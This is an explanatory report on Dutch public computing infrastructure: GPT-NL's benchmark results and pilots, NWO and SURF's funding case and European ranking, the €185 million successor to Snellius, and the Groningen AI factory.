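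The GPT-NL team also fine-tuned OLMo 2, a 32-billion-parameter model from Ai2, on Snellius. After fine-tuning on the same examples, OLMo did only slightly better than GPT-NL on the project's own tests, although it had been pre-trained on about six times as much text. This seems encouraging for GPT-NL, but the test questions came from the same sources as the fine-tuning examples, and another language model, Qwen 3, graded the answers. On EuroEval, an independent collection of tests, the fine-tuned models did poorly on many tasks and ranked in a different order. The team also failed to reproduce the expected results when it fine-tuned OLMo on Ai2's own examples, and it had not found out why. These experiments used GPT-NL as it was after the second pass, so they do not measure the final model.

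### Test results

The team also ran EuroEval on GPT-NL before fine-tuning. The tests use different scoring methods, so scores in this table are not comparable across rows.

| Task | Dutch score | English score |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising positive and negative reviews | 90% | 58% |
| Summarising | 61% | 67% |
| Answering questions about a text | 51% | 66% |
| Finding names in a text | 36% | 38% |
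| Recognising incorrect sentences | 19% | 17% |
| General knowledge | 2% | 10% |
| Common sense | −2% | 3% |

A model that guessed would score zero on the last two tests. In separate tests during pre-training, GPT-NL also scored close to chance on Dutch versions of these tasks. The multiple-choice format may partly explain this, since a model that has not been fine-tuned often fails to answer with a single letter. GPT-NL did better at summarising and answering questions about a text, which are closer to what the team built it for.

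But those tasks often involve long documents, which GPT-NL handles badly. The team extended the amount of text the model can take in from 4,096 tokens to 16,384 and tested whether it could find and combine information in that text. Its average score fell from 80% at 4,096 tokens to 70% at 16,384, while that of Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, fell from 95% to 92%. These results are again from the version after the second pass, but the gap between the two models at 4,096 tokens suggests that the extension is only part of the problem.

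GPT-NL's product manager, Saskia Lensink, said in TNO's progress report that the model already summarised better than older models such as "ChatGPT-3", which is a low standard for a model entering use in 2026. She also argued that GPT-NL does not have to match the world's best models as long as it is useful in practice. An organisation that cannot send confidential files to a foreign company may find a weaker model on its own servers good enough.

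### Pilots and release

TNO made a demonstration of GPT-NL that runs on Snellius. When a user presses a button on a website, a script submits a Slurm job that loads the model onto GPU nodes and connects it to a chat window. This works for tests, but a public service could not depend on jobs that may wait in a queue and have a time limit. The first outside users run the model on local hardware instead.

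Five pilots of GPT-NL began in February 2026. One tests it in Gem, a chatbot that almost 30 municipalities use and that held nearly 70,000 conversations in 2024. Another compares it with the model behind HIP, a tool that helps civil servants write clearer letters. The Ministry of the Interior is testing it for a digital assistant that answers questions about government services. The NFI is fine-tuning it to sort forensic evidence, and TNO wants to use it for work with confidential documents.

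Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* reported that the number of pilot customers was to reach ten by spring. The national library joined in June, when CENL's *KB Becomes Launching Partner of GPT-NL* (2026) still described the model as under development. By late 2026, the media company DPG Media was also testing the model.

TNO planned a wider release for the second half of 2026, including access for researchers, but it is unclear whether this has happened. The code is to be open source, but anyone who wants the trained parameters will need a licence, so that TNO knows who has the model and can tell them if a data supplier withdraws its text.

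## Demand, funding and the replacement of Snellius

In November 2025, NWO and SURF warned that the Netherlands no longer had enough computing capacity for its researchers. They asked the next cabinet for an extra €165 million a year for digital research infrastructure. Use of Snellius had almost doubled in two years. National budgets had hardly risen since 2019, while energy, staff and chips had become more expensive.

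NWO and SURF also argued that other countries had overtaken the Netherlands, which fell from seventh in Europe before 2015 to twentieth by November 2024 for supercomputing relative to the size of its economy.

### How the ranking works

NWO and SURF started with the European systems that TOP500 classed as academic or research machines in November 2024. They added up the Linpack speeds for each country, sharing out the EuroHPC machines among the member countries, and divided the total by gross domestic product (GDP):

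score = total Linpack speed in gigaflop/s ÷ GDP in millions of dollars

| Rank | Country | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Switzerland | 509.9 |
| 2 | Finland | 321.1 |
| 3 | Denmark | 188.6 |
| 6 | France | 80.5 |
| 10 | Germany | 73.4 |
| 17 | Belgium | 43.5 |
| 19 | United Kingdom | 21.7 |
| 20 | Netherlands | 21.6 |

Relative to the size of their economies, Germany has more than three times the supercomputing speed of the Netherlands, Finland 15 times and Switzerland almost 24 times.

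Dutch GDP is about $1.2 trillion, so a score of 21.6 corresponds to about 26 petaflop/s. The four partitions of Snellius add up to 24.8 petaflop/s, so most of the Dutch score comes from one machine. Dutch News' *Dutch science out for the count because of slow supercomputers* (2025) must also have added the partitions together when it ranked Snellius 78th in the world with almost 25 petaflop/s, because TOP500 lists them separately and lower down.

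A single purchase can therefore change a country's rank considerably. The H100 partition of Snellius entered the TOP500 in the month that NWO and SURF used for their ranking. Without it, the Dutch score would have been about 10, and only Russia would have ranked lower among the 24 countries listed. Small countries with a large machine do especially well. Finland hosts LUMI, and even after LUMI's speed is shared out, Finland's score corresponds to about a quarter of it.

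### What NWO and SURF asked for

Most of the €165 million was for things other than Snellius.

| Millions of euros per year | Current budget | Extra requested | Part of the extra for computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| National facilities | 47.5 | 51.5 | 14.0 |
| Local facilities at universities and other institutions | 95.0 | 63.5 | 20.0 |
| Data-intensive research | 13.5 | 50.0 | 17.0 |
| Total | 156.0 | 165.0 | 51.0 |

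The last category covers very large experiments, such as those at CERN and the radio telescope LOFAR, whose data would overwhelm the ordinary facilities. National computing, which includes Snellius and SURF's research cloud, would get €14 million more, an increase of two thirds on its current €20.5 million. NWO and SURF wanted almost as much for expert staff as for computing, €50 million across the three categories, because researchers need help to use the hardware well.

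NWO and SURF put some future research needs at exascale or beyond, meaning at least 1,000 petaflop/s, or about 30 times the speed of Snellius. These include climate models with a resolution of 1 to 5 kilometres that cover more than a century, finely detailed simulations of turbulence and models of whole cells.

They did not propose a Dutch machine of that size. They see computing facilities as a staircase. A researcher develops a program on a university cluster, scales it up on Snellius and takes the largest calculations to a European machine. They argue that without the national step, the jump could be too large. The request also included €9 million a year for taking part in European projects. The government had so far funded this with one-off grants, which often came too late and were too small.

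### How well the case holds up

All eleven people who wrote the report work for either SURF, which runs Snellius, or NWO, which allocates computing time on it. The organisations they consulted, including the associations of universities and medical centres, also stood to gain from more funding.

The timing was also political, as NWO and SURF published the report on 10 December 2025, during the formation of a new cabinet, and invited members of parliament to a breakfast session the same day. *Aanbieding rapport Reken er maar (niet meer) op*, an internal note from the education ministry (OCW), describes the report as an initiative of NWO and SURF that the ministry had encouraged but not formally commissioned. Civil servants thought, however, that the ministry or parliament would probably have asked for such a report if NWO and SURF had not written one.

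The growth in use is good evidence that researchers want more computing time, but weaker evidence of a shortage, because use could not have grown so much without the nodes that SURF added in 2023 and 2024. Waiting times or rejected applications would measure a shortage more directly, but the report has figures for neither. Aaij's estimate that NWO approves more than 95% of well-prepared large requests suggests that any shortage shows up mainly in waiting times.

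The ranking is a poor guide to research quality. The United Kingdom, one of Europe's strongest countries in science, has almost the same score as the Netherlands, and Bulgaria's is more than twice as high. The ranking also leaves out clusters too small for the TOP500. Dutch universities spend about €35 million a year on their own clusters, more than the country spends on national computing, although other countries have such clusters too.

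The Dutch share of data storage in the main computing centres for CERN's Large Hadron Collider has halved since 2009. This is better evidence for the claimed decline because it doesn't depend on GDP or Linpack, and the storage share affects how much Dutch researchers can contribute to an international project.

The amounts are harder to check. Universities estimated that they wanted the computing capacity of their local clusters to grow by 50% to 100% a year. NWO and SURF wanted national facilities to regain their relative position of ten to twenty years ago. Higher prices and more users make a strong case for spending more than in 2019, but the case for €14 million is much weaker because NWO and SURF did not show how they arrived at that figure.

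The government does not seem to have tested the figures publicly. Moes (2025), then education minister, promised parliament a substantive response in early 2026. After the change of cabinet, his successor Letschert postponed it to the third quarter at the latest. In June she accepted the main conclusion, that Dutch science needed extra investment in digital infrastructure, but did not discuss the ranking or the €165 million. There appears to be no separate response and no independent review of the report.

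### The €185 million for a successor

On 26 June 2026, the education minister told parliament that Snellius urgently needed replacing and that she had committed a one-off €185 million for its successor. The letter (Ministerie van OCW, 2026) allocates about €70 million in 2027, €48 million in 2028, €54 million in 2029 and €14 million in 2030. The plans were still subject to the cabinet's budget decisions in August, and it is unclear whether those decisions changed the amount.

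The sum is more than nine times the €20 million budget of 2021. The new machine will not necessarily be nine times as large, because chips have become more expensive and the letter does not specify whether the money must also cover electricity, housing or staff. The sum also exceeds the €126 million that NWO and SURF's extra €14 million a year for national computing would have provided from 2027 to 2035.

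But it is a single payment, and they had asked for a permanent increase. The budget table has nothing for the supercomputer from 2031 onwards. To pay for later machines, NWO and SURF's member institutions have promised to double their annual savings from 2027. The letter does not give the amount they save now.

The cabinet has essentially agreed to buy a new machine without funding most of the wider system that NWO and SURF described. NWO is to receive €22 million to €28 million a year until 2031, and €35.3 million a year after that, for several kinds of research infrastructure. Digital infrastructure has to share this money with international memberships and a research centre for the planned Einstein Telescope. There is no separate amount for university clusters.

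Monterie (2026) reported in *Kabinet trekt 185 miljoen euro uit voor nieuwe nationale supercomputer* that the government would prefer to order the machine in Europe. The condition in the letter is a little looser, requiring NWO and SURF to give European technology a central place "where possible" and to promote digital autonomy, security and energy efficiency. A European manufacturer could satisfy part of this and still use American chips. These seem likely for AI training because there is no established European alternative to GPUs from NVIDIA and AMD.

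The letter has no opening date for the successor and no closing date for Snellius. The trade publication Computable reported that the replacement was planned for 2027, which researchers in an earlier NWO and SURF study already considered too late. In a 2019 letter, the minister at the time also described Cartesius, Snellius's predecessor, as urgently in need of replacement and set aside money for a new machine (Tweede Kamer, 2019). Snellius opened about two years later. At that pace, its successor would open in 2028, when the oldest Snellius nodes will be seven years old. A first phase could open sooner, since more than a third of the money is due in 2027, but SURF would probably have to keep at least part of Snellius running until the new machine is ready.

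### The AI factory in Groningen

The Netherlands is also getting a second large public machine, in Groningen, as part of an AI factory, EuroHPC's name for a supercomputer built for AI together with a centre that helps people use it. According to Directoraat-generaal Economie en Digitalisering's *Voortgangsbrief Nederlandse AI-fabriek* (2026), a progress letter to parliament, the AI factory will cost about €200 million. National ministries have reserved €70 million and the region up to €60 million, which leaves about €70 million for EuroHPC. SURF and TNO are building it with the Dutch AI coalition AIC4NL, a group of organisations in the north of the country and a new foundation.

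| | Successor to Snellius | AI factory |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Scientific computing of all kinds | Developing AI models and applications |
| Users | Mainly researchers at Dutch institutions | Researchers, start-ups, smaller companies and public bodies |
| Funding | €185 million from the education ministry, plus savings by NWO and SURF's members | About €200 million from EuroHPC, national ministries and the region |
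| Buyer | NWO and SURF | EuroHPC, with the Dutch consortium |
| Full operation | No date announced | Early 2028 |

The two machines overlap in their use for AI research. A project like GPT-NL, which used a quarter of Snellius's H100s for half a year, would suit the AI factory well. Moving such projects to Groningen would free GPUs for others, but would do little for a climate researcher whose model runs on CPUs. NWO and SURF expect the AI factory to be used mainly for training and fine-tuning scientific models and less for running finished ones, although they expect demand for running them to keep growing. EuroHPC is partly funding the AI factory, so users from other countries will presumably get some of its computing time.

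In September 2026, SURF chose Eurofiber to house the machine in its existing data centre on the Zernike Campus in Groningen. The facility should be ready during 2027. IO+'s *Eurofiber gaat Groningse AI-fabriek huisvesten* (2026) describes a design that cools the AI processors directly, without using drinking or surface water, and supplies nearly all the waste heat to a district heating network, enough for about 2,000 homes. Batteries will help limit the load on the local electricity grid.

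*Eurofiber gaat Groningse ai-fabriek huisvesten voor SURF* (Monterie, 2026) reports that the computer is to have about 1,800 GPUs. Snellius has 640, all of older types than a machine opening in 2028 is likely to use. The final number may be lower, however. A month earlier, *Ai-supercomputer Groningen boet aan rekenkracht in door oplopende kosten* (Monterie, 2026) reported that the machine would probably be less powerful than planned because sharply higher component prices were straining its €64 million investment budget. With 1,800 GPUs, that budget comes to about €36,000 per GPU, which presumably also has to cover the CPUs, memory and network. The same prices will affect what €185 million can buy for Snellius's successor.

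### What AI researchers can use until 2028

Snellius will remain the main national machine for AI research for at least another year, with LUMI as the next step for large projects. Researchers can also apply to AI factories in other European countries. Until the Groningen computer is ready, the main task of the Dutch AI factory's expertise centre is to help companies, researchers and public bodies with these applications. The centre was due to start in mid-2026 in the former Niemeyer factory in Groningen.

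SURF is also a partner in Alice Recoque, a European exascale machine in France. Computable reported that this investment gives Dutch researchers direct access to part of the machine's computing time, on top of what they can apply for through EuroHPC. NWO and SURF call the Netherlands a very modest participant in both this project and LUMI.

### The quantum computer and MERGE

SURF will host a quantum computer next to Snellius. The system is called EuroSSQ-HPC (EuroHPC JU, 2025), after its semiconductor spin qubits, which store information in a magnetic property of particles such as electrons in a chip. The two machines will be linked so that a program can run most of its calculations on Snellius and send particular steps to the quantum computer. Students, researchers and companies will be able to use the linked machines, according to Nikhef's *SURF host European quantumcomputer* (2024). NWO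 and SURF caution that the technology's value is still unproven. If Snellius closes within a few years, SURF will have to connect the quantum computer to the successor.

MERGE is a joint project that will bring more CERN data to Snellius. David Groep, who leads Nikhef's research computing programme, also wants to use it to make computing more energy-efficient and to help researchers turn small analyses into ones that run continuously at a global scale.
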